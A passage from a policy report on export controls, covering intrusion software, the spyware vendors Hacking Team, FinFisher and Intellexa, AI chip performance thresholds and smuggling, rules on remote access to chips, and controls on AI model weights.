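The Chinese case remains difficult. BIS's interim rule states that the exemption for disclosing knowledge applies whatever kind of user receives it. BIS counts network administrators among the people responsible for repairs, so the ministry's own administrators could probably receive her notes. But BIS's 2022 answers state that exports to government users in the listed countries need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure. The two statements are consistent only if the second refers to items that are still controlled, such as a program for delivering the exploit,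 and not to knowledge that the exemption has already released. A careful lawyer can work this out, but a researcher who reads only the answers might conclude that she must apply for a licence or keep the flaw to herself.

### What critics still found too broad

The interim rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. The drop suggests that the revisions had met the most serious objections, although some of the original critics may have lost interest. The remaining complaints were narrower, and BIS answered most of them with guidance instead of changing the rule.

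Several commenters thought the exemptions were too narrow, because researchers often share knowledge of attacks when there is no particular flaw to repair, and firms exchange information to prevent incidents as well as to respond to them. BIS replied that most of this material, such as descriptions of attackers' methods or warnings that a product has a flaw, had never been controlled. It accepted that the exemptions do not cover general research exchanges, because they require the recipient to be responsible for a repair. Researchers who intend to publish may rely on the separate exemption for fundamental research. In practice, the gap mainly affects private research with colleagues in China or Vietnam, since ACE covers exchanges between allied countries.

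Another commenter warned that American companies would have to check whether each foreign bug hunter worked for a government before speaking to them. BIS agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the requirement, arguing that a government could otherwise obtain the tools through consultants. In BIS's own example, an American company may train the security staff of a corporate partner in a restricted country without a licence, but needs one if the partner invites even a few local officials to the session.

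Commenters also found the rule hard to read, partly because its restrictions were written as exceptions to exceptions. BIS reorganised them and added a detailed list of government users, which includes airports, utilities and telephone companies if the state holds at least 25 per cent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. These changes made the rule more precise, but an exporter now needs to know who owns a foreign company as well as what it does.

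The Wassenaar exemptions of 2017 were still in force when Bromley and Brockmann published their guide in 2026. The exemptions leave doubt about exploits used to test a client's defences, since such an exploit may use a flaw the supplier already knows about, leaving nothing to disclose.

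## How the spyware trade responded to the controls

The drafters of the 2013 controls on intrusion software were targeting a small group of companies that sell spyware to governments. Since 1 January 2015, such companies in the European Union have needed a licence to sell their systems outside the Union. Three of these companies have since run into serious trouble. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general licence, FinFisher went bankrupt during a German investigation, and a Greek court convicted the founder of Intellexa in a case that did not involve export law.

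### Hacking Team, FinFisher and Intellexa

The Milan company Hacking Team sold police forces and intelligence agencies a program that takes over a target's computer or phone. According to *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, Privacy International wrote to the Italian authorities in March 2014, before the new entries took effect in the EU. It cited evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the software, and asked Italy to impose a catch-all control.

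Once the entries became law, Italy required a licence, and on 3 April 2015 its economics ministry granted Hacking Team a global one. A global licence lets an exporter sell to many destinations without seeking approval for each sale. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists the 46 countries covered, which included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan as well as Canada and Japan. A year earlier, Human Rights Watch had documented Ethiopia's use of the company's software against opposition members and journalists abroad.

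The ministry withdrew the licence in the spring of 2016. It cited "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. It named no country, but Italy was then in a bitter dispute with Egypt over the murder in Cairo of an Italian researcher, Giulio Regeni. The company could still sell inside the EU, but it now had to seek approval case by case for the 46 countries. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that, according to its spokesman, the company expected to get approvals. Neither the software nor the list entry had changed between the two decisions.

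The harm from losing the licence is hard to separate from the harm done in July 2015, when intruders published the company's internal files. A new owner took over the company in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs.

The FinFisher case is the clearest example of a vendor accused of breaking the new rules. WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023) reports the Munich public prosecutor's account that the licensing requirement "posed an existential threat" to the group. For sales to countries other than EU members and a few close allies, its managers allegedly moved the paperwork to a company in Bulgaria but kept running everything from Munich. At the end of January 2015, four weeks after the requirement took effect, the group made a contract worth 5.04 million euros for monitoring software, hardware, technical support and training. The contract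 named the Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the customer. According to the prosecutors, no such directorate existed and the real buyer was the Turkish secret service. The Local, a news site, reports that the prosecutors also said neither Germany nor Bulgaria had licensed the export.

FinFisher's software surfaced in 2017 on a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign website, disguised as an app for people attending protests. In July 2019, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal campaign group in Berlin, and three other organisations filed a criminal complaint. According to ECCHR, investigators searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020 and seized the companies' accounts. FinFisher then stopped trading, and filed for insolvency in March 2022. ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil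 society organizations* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged four managers on 3 May 2023. There appears to be no public report of a verdict.

Intellexa is a younger company, and it spread its business more widely. Its founder, Tal Dilian, is a former Israeli intelligence officer who had earlier co-founded Circles, a phone-surveillance firm. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and five companies. It described a group with a software company in Greece and two companies in Ireland, a reseller and the holder of the distribution rights. A company in North Macedonia developed the group's spyware, Predator, after taking over the work from a company in Hungary. North Macedonia belongs to neither the EU nor the Wassenaar Arrangement.

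The Greek proceedings began with victims inside Greece. In March 2022 the journalist Thanasis Koukakis learned that Predator spyware had infected his phone, and four months later the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis learned that his had been targeted, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026). Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials in July 2024.

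On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou, the former Intellexa manager Felix Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos, whose Greek security firm bought Predator, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) lists the offences as unlawful access to information systems, breach of the privacy of communications and interference with personal data. The court imposed sentences of more than 126 years, of which they would serve eight under Greek law, and all four remain free until their appeals end, according to the news site The Record. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the court also sent its records to prosecutors, who may investigate other people.

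### Ways around a licence

The best-evidenced way around the controls is to move the seller to another country, as FinFisher's managers allegedly did on paper. Other vendors use independent brokers and resellers. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, maps their roles. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) summarises its finding that these middlemen have arranged deals that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented. This counts against Anderson's expectation in 2015 that spyware would seldom pass through third countries because its vendors must support each customer. A reseller can provide much of that support itself, or introduce a customer whom the vendor then supports directly.

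Even within the EU, a spyware company can gain by choosing which state to sell from, because all member states apply the same regulation but each makes its own licensing decisions. Circles began in Cyprus and now operates from Bulgaria, although its reasons for moving are not public.

Splitting a product among several companies makes it harder for any one government to see a whole sale. The 2013 text lists the server that controls the spyware but not the program on the victim's phone, so a group can write the program in one country and supply the server from another. Exporting the server still requires a licence if the country it leaves from has adopted the entries. Splitting the product helps the group most when that country has weak rules. The Treasury's description of Intellexa fits this pattern, but it does not establish that the group divided the work to avoid licences.

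A vendor could also sell access as a service. BIS accepts that a penetration tester who runs software from a server in the United States against a foreign client's network has not exported anything. A spyware firm that kept its server at home and sold its customer only the intercepted messages could make the same argument, but it would be doing the hacking itself and would risk prosecution for it. None of the three cases depended on this arrangement.

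The last method is relabelling. Khan's network shipped centrifuge parts as "used machinery". Munich prosecutors allege that FinFisher's managers knew who their real buyer was and invented a customs office to hide that buyer from the licensing office.

### Sales that governments approved

A vendor does not need these methods if its government will approve the sale. Israel's defence ministry licenses exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2021 a consortium of journalists reported that governments had used Pegasus against journalists and activists in many countries. NSO had sold it under licences, so a better definition of intrusion software would not have stopped those sales. Israel responded mainly by changing its policy. In November 2021 it reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy such tools from 102 to 37.

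The European side of the same corporate group is better documented. In 2014 NSO's owner also bought Circles, whose products mostly exploit weaknesses in the international telephone system to locate phones and intercept calls. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) describes records from 2018 to 2023 in which Bulgaria's export control commission licensed Circles to export to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. Its customers included intelligence services, police and private firms, and it also had licences to export to NSO in Israel.

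The records show what the commission was willing to allow, but they do not establish that Circles delivered anything. At least ten of the 15 countries had also been on Hacking Team's Italian licence. Bulgaria's economy minister told Human Rights Watch that the ministry has "zero tolerance for abuses" and does not allow exports that conflict with the country's human rights commitments.

Poland approved telecommunications interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had assessed the risk of human rights violations and found none. Rwandan authorities had been using Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. EU rules require states to refuse a licence where there is a "clear risk" of internal repression, but each state decides what counts as clear.

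### Licence figures and the size of the market

The EU publishes some figures on licences for cyber-surveillance items, a category that covers intrusion software and equipment for intercepting phone calls and monitoring internet traffic. The latest figures, for 2024, are in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
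|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

Refusals were somewhat more common than for other dual-use goods. Member states refused 487 exports of those other goods in 2024 and granted 18,549 individual licences, so their refusal rate was at most about 2.6 per cent. A low refusal rate could mean that officials are lenient or that vendors do not apply when they expect a refusal.

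Only 18 of the 320 applications in this category in 2024, about 6 per cent, were for intrusion software, the entry that caused so much alarm among researchers. Another 233 were for telecommunications interception systems. These figures do not show whether European spyware firms sell little intrusion software, sell it from elsewhere or sell it without applying.

The published export figures do not show who bought what. In its January 2024 guidelines, the Commission tells states to report items and destinations in separate lists, and to give decisions only as totals. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that fuller figures might identify them. Human Rights Watch replied that the 2021 regulation calls for the information and that the lists contain no company names.

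Human Rights Watch then asked every member state for its own data. Seven states supplied it, and eight authorities answered that they had reported no such exports. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which include some of the largest exporters, refused or did not reply. Sweden had reported no applications for 2023, although trade data show foreign sales by MSAB, a Swedish company whose devices extract the contents of locked phones. The Swedish authority explained that such tools may fall outside the category because their makers did not "specially design" them for covert surveillance.

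Outside researchers have measured the market using company records, leaks and press reports. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, published in September 2024 as the first edition of its spyware dataset, identified 435 entities in 42 countries, with concentrations in Israel, Italy and India. Only 49 were vendors, and most of the others were investors, individuals and related companies. By March 2026 the known market had grown to more than 500 entities, according to Panagiotopoulos.

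Schneier on Security's *Surveying the Global Spyware Market* quotes a passage from the update saying that the rise in resellers and brokers may come from more extensive data collection, and that the dataset almost certainly still undercounts them. The count is therefore poor evidence that the trade is growing, but it does show that the controls did not shrink it to a handful of firms.

### Rules aimed at users and conduct

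Since 2021, governments have added measures that depend less on what the software does and more on who sells it, who buys it and what they do with it.

The EU's rewritten dual-use regulation took effect in September 2021. Article 5 extends the licence requirement to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Cyber-surveillance items are those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. The Commission's October 2024 guidelines give facial recognition, location tracking and video surveillance as examples of products that may need attention.

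The clause depends heavily on exporters, who must tell their national authority if their own checks show that a customer may misuse an unlisted product. The authority then decides whether to require a licence. Human Rights Watch objects that the regulation does not oblige companies to look for such risks, and that reporting them is against companies' interest. The German licensing office has tried to close this gap with a leaflet warning exporters that wilfully ignoring obvious signs may count as knowledge.

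Bromley and Brockmann, in their 2026 guide, knew of no state that had applied the clause. The clause would have made no difference to Circles, whose products were already on the list. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation by September 2026, and in July it announced a consultation on export control policy that would cover cyber-surveillance (Yang 2026, *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review*).

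The American measures name particular firms and people. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a licence. BIS added NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, in November 2021, and four companies of the Intellexa group in July 2023. A listing cuts a firm off from American computers, software and knowledge of software flaws, and makes banks and investors wary, but it does not forbid the firm to sell spyware. An American investment group nevertheless bought control of NSO in October 2025, while it was still listed.

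A listing covers only the companies it names, and spyware groups can set up new ones. BIS's rule extending restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies would help with subsidiaries, but BIS has suspended it. The rule also would not automatically cover a new company that a listed company's founder owns directly.

Sanctions and visa bans apply to individuals instead. The Treasury's sanctions of March 2024 froze any American assets that Dilian and Hamou had and barred Americans from dealing with them. The Treasury removed Hamou and two other people from the sanctions list in December 2025, and the Athens court convicted Hamou two months later. In February 2024 the State Department announced a policy of refusing visas to people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse, and to their close relatives. It does not publish the names, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the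 policy has affected.

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 as a diplomatic effort to deal with commercial hacking tools and services. It covers spyware, software flaws and hackers for hire, so it includes hacking sold as a service, which an export licence may not cover. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes the code as "voluntary and non-binding". The French Foreign Ministry counted 21 governments in support when the code was launched in April 2025. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that there were 27 by July 2026. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools, so even if every supporter is also a buyer, roughly three quarters of the buyers have not signed.

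The organisers have also consulted on a second code, for companies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools*. The Record reported from the Paris conference that critics note the firms taking part, such as NCC Group and Thales, do not sell the services that cause concern. A voluntary code has little influence over vendors that don't take part. It is more likely to be useful for committing governments, the vendors' only customers for the most intrusive products, to buy more carefully.

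### Failure, or a legal hook

On one reading, the component control failed. More than ten years after the entries took effect, European companies can still get licences to sell surveillance systems to governments that spy on journalists. Officials refuse about one application in twenty-four, and Dilian was able to move from one surveillance company to another. On this view, the 2013 text burdened researchers for years and did little to hinder the companies it was meant for.

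The other reading is that the control gave officials a power they had lacked, and that the results depend on whether they use it. Italy could withdraw Hacking Team's licence because the company needed one. Prosecutors in Munich have to prove that the managers exported a listed product without permission, but not whom the Turkish secret service spied on. Before 2015 they would have needed another ground, such as the encryption controls that Britain had applied to FinFisher in 2012. Licensing also created evidence. Human Rights Watch could connect Circles to 15 countries only because Bulgaria had required the company to apply for licences.

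Export law can help when a spyware vendor's customer is a foreign state, because the offence takes place in the seller's country. FinFisher's software, for example, targeted people in Turkey, where the alleged customer was part of the state. Ordinary criminal law reached the same kind of vendor in the Greek convictions, but that case had victims in Greece and a Greek court willing to hear them, so it doesn't show that export law is unnecessary.

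The second reading fits the three cases better, but the power works slowly and is easy to nullify. More than eight years passed between FinFisher's Turkish contract and the charges, by which time the company had shut down. If the Bulgarian firm had been the true exporter and had held a licence, as Circles did, the Munich prosecutors would probably have had no export case.

The definition caused most of the argument after 2013 but mattered little to any of this. The licensing offices knew that these products were on the list, and the disputed decisions were about customers. It is still impossible to tell from the Commission's totals whether those decisions have become stricter. Human Rights Watch wants states to report each application's exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome, which would make it possible to check.

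## AI chips and performance thresholds

Spyware vendors and security researchers argued for years about whether their programs met the 2013 definition. There is less room to argue about chips, because their speed can be measured. In October 2022 the United States began using such measurements to decide which AI chips need a licence for export to China.

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. Specialised chips do many of these calculations at once, and the largest models need thousands of such chips working together. Chips are easy to count and few companies make them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give two more reasons for controlling them in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Big clusters of chips are hard to hide because they fill data centres and draw a lot of power, and because chips are physical objects,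 a seller can withhold them from a particular buyer.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object that AI has no distinctive hardware or software that a government could restrict without also hampering ordinary computing. Neural networks, the basis of today's models, date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and graphics processors have many other uses. In their view, only its training data distinguishes AI, so they would restrict militarily useful data instead. They also argue that computing power is a poor guide to a model's abilities, because developers have matched large models with far less of it.

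A performance threshold can be applied to a common type of part, as the nuclear control list's entry for frequency changers shows. The chip limits also distinguish parts by performance rather than type, and they work only as long as few ordinary buyers want chips above the limits.

### The formulas and the limits

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

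MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the factor of 2 counts it as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers. A typical AI chip handles twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, so the product of MacTOPS and bit length is about the same at either size.

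The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors.

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, had just released the H100. That chip performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. Its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions and needed an export licence.

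Nvidia then made two chips for Chinese customers. The H800 had the H100's processing performance but links of only 400 gigabytes per second, and the A800 was a version of the older A100, whose TPP is 4,992, with slower links. Slow links matter when thousands of chips train one model, because the chips constantly exchange results and may sit idle while they wait. Engineers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work differently, so the limit on links handicapped Chinese developers much less than a limit on processing would have.

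The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. BIS had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered nearly the same ability to train models as the controlled ones. It dropped the condition on links and set these limits:

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
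| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS added density so that a buyer could not replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a maker cut the H100's design, which occupies 814 square millimetres, into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, well below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19.4, so it would need a licence. Ten pieces with a TPP of 1,583 each would fall below every limit, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

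Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 148 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 per cent below the limit of 2,400. Its silicon area is unchanged, so its performance density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip of that speed.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
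|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, so it is a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster. When a trained model writes text, it produces one word or fragment at a time, and for each one the chip must read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights and a single user, an H100 could do this at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times. The 2023 limits did not cover memory, so Chinese firms could still get a good chip for running models.

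The nuclear guidelines guard against buyers who order goods just under a threshold and improve them later. With chips, the seller itself lowered the performance, openly and lawfully, and sales in a large market paid for each new design. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20, one of these redesigned chips, needed a licence. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had already put certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, under control as a separate component.

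The limits also affected some of the ordinary computing that Khlaaf and colleagues had in mind. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285. BIS had tried to spare such products by exempting chips with a TPP under 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. It also allowed sales of faster consumer chips to China if the exporter notified it first and no agency objected within 25 days. Nvidia still released a slower card for China, with a TPP of about 4,708.

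### Smuggling

Nobody records smuggled chips, so estimates of the trade vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Prosecutors have dealt with a small part of this. In November 2025 they charged four people over shipments to China through Malaysia and Thailand, some of them arranged by a Florida company that presented itself as a property business. The following month the Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least 160 million dollars' worth of H100s and the newer H200s. In a related case prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At roughly 30,000 dollars a chip, the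 Houston scheme involved about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024.

The largest recent penalties for companies concerned other parts of the supply chain. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists penalties of about $252 million for Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and $140 million for Cadence over chip design tools. Both are big, established exporters with records that BIS can examine, which makes them easier to punish than a front company that exists for a few months.

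The most prominent case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. It reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through its territory to Malaysia. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but no court has found that Megaspeed broke the law.

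On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is more credible because it went against his company's interest, but he gave no figure, so it does not narrow the estimates. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He said the company had built software, called Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop it alone.

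Chips appeal to regulators because their supply chain is concentrated, but that concentration ends at the first sale. One company knows where nearly every new AI chip goes first. The chips then pass to server makers, distributors and data-centre operators in many countries, and officials face the same problem they had with Khan's middlemen.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use a controlled chip without importing it. It can send its data to a data centre in another country, train the model there and bring back the weights. No controlled hardware crosses the Chinese border, so a rule on shipments to China does not apply.

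BIS's 2023 rule already cited published reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. In response, BIS required licences to supply companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they were located, and asked cloud providers to comment on further rules. The control still did not cover companies that only rented chips from a foreign owner. The licence requirement itself became uncertain in May 2025, when the government announced that it would not enforce a broader rule that had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. Exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, and a year later BIS said that it did (Holland & Knight, 2026).

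At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), had already taken effect. It applies only if a data centre provides such customers with "significant" computing power.

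According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked to work as one. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP limit, or about 758 H100s.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. Together those chips had a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times this limit. But the limit applies to the speed of the chips a customer uses, not to how long it uses them. A firm could rent 757 H800s without anybody needing a licence and do the same work in about five months, provided that the smaller cluster ran as efficiently. The rule would therefore delay a model of that size by about three months. A model that needed fifty times as much computing would take more than twenty years under the same limit, which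 would rule it out in practice.

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media, since BIS does not see them as a security threat. It covers chips that a data centre already owns. An operator that later begins renting more than the limit to Chinese customers must get a licence, and operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule depends on operators finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

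### Lost sales and Chinese models

Refused sales cost chip companies much more than licence paperwork does. Nvidia took a charge of 4.5 billion dollars in the quarter to April 2025, mostly for H20 chips that it could no longer sell. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and he called the controls a failure. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the loss is not in dispute.

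Smaller exporters complained more about complexity. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter warned that firms without specialist lawyers would refuse lawful sales out of caution, and another said the rule affected tens of millions of parts, programs and documents. BIS simplified the calculation in response. It defended acting without long notice, arguing that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

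Some of the lost sales went to Chinese competitors. A member of Congress, commenting on the 2022 rule, had passed on a constituent's prediction that this would happen. Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's, has benefited most. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips might itself violate American export controls. Chinese policy also favored domestic chips. After the US government agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and would have supported one without the American controls, so it is hard to say how much of the shift the controls caused.

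The effect on Chinese AI models is even more disputed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which were legal to export until the autumn of 2023. V3 performed about as well as leading American models at a reported cost of under 6 million dollars for the final training run. This is better evidence that the threshold was badly drawn than that chip controls are useless, though many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

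DeepSeek's efficient use of computing power supports Khlaaf and colleagues on one point, that better algorithms weaken a ban on chips. But developers can also use better algorithms to get more out of a large cluster, so whoever has more chips keeps an advantage.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This lag doesn't show how much the controls achieved, because American companies were already ahead before October 2022 and had more money, and Chinese developers stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips throughout the period. There is no before-and-after comparison like Dobkin and Nicosia's study of the methamphetamine cut-off, because the chip controls tightened in steps, and each step left a loophole that took a year or more to close.

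BIS justified the 2023 rule by citing the use of AI in weapons design, military planning and cyber attacks. Scores on public tests are a poor measure of how useful a model is for these purposes.

### The January 2026 rule and its critics

In January 2026 the government loosened the control for some chips far above its own thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for sales of these chips to China with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well under both limits. It has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's, and faster memory than either chip.

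The exporter must also certify that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need;
- shipments of that chip to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that nobody on a restricted list can use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

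The volume cap is loose. If Nvidia sold 600,000 of a given chip at home, it could apply to send 300,000 to China, more than twice the median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024. The rule also treats the same customer differently depending on where it is. Sales of H200s to a Chinese company in China get case-by-case review, while sales to its subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

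Nvidia defends selling its chips by arguing that the United States is best served if the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. It argues that buyers who are refused will turn to Huawei, ending American influence over them. Unlike smuggling, a licensed sale also comes with a named buyer and conditions on use.

Critics reply that the rule gives up control of the component that mattered most. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused Huang and his allies in the administration of profiting from sales that could let the Chinese military use American AI technology against the United States. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If that is right, case-by-case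 review did less to protect security than the rule's text suggests. The Justice Department had also announced the Houston guilty plea on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales, which undercut enforcement.

At the end of 2026, the most advanced chips remain barred from China, but the H200 may be sold there with a licence. The November rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, though sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. It also formally repeals a worldwide licensing system from January 2025, which covered chips and some model weights and which the government never enforced. BIS states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent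 had said that the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the department might have held back to protect relations with China.

Congress is considering tighter rules. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chips and having the Commerce Department track chips after sale. Tracking would address a weakness common to the smuggling cases, in which officials often do not know where a chip is even though they know its exact speed.

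## American controls on AI models: weights in 2025, whole models in 2026

Chip controls apply to the machines that train and run AI models. BIS has also tried to control the models themselves and the software that makes them. In January 2020 it listed one narrow kind of software for analysing satellite images, and in January 2025 it listed the weights of the largest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department bypassed the list and wrote to one company about two named models.

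### Satellite imagery software, 2020

In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on controlling 14 broad fields of "emerging" technology, one of which was artificial intelligence. The entry that it published on 6 January 2020 was much narrower. It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite photographs. The software also had to do all of the following:

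- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects in the imagery, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of the object sought and examples of other things;
- make the examples of the object more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network on both sets of examples;
- find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern with that of the examples.

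A product that lacked any one of these features was outside the entry. A program that used an already trained network to look for tanks needed no licence under this entry, because it did no training itself. A program that engineers ran by typing commands needed none either, because it had no graphical interface. The entry also named only one type of network. By the end of 2020, researchers had shown that transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, could recognise images too.

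The few products that met every condition needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost no licence exceptions applied. BIS placed the entry in a temporary category whose entries lapse after a year unless the agency renews them.

The imagery entry alarmed hardly anyone, but a maker could avoid it by removing a menu. The definition of intrusion software had the opposite fault, because it alarmed people whom nobody meant to control.

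### The weights of closed models, 2025

On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this rule put the weights of advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. The rule also set worldwide limits on chip exports.

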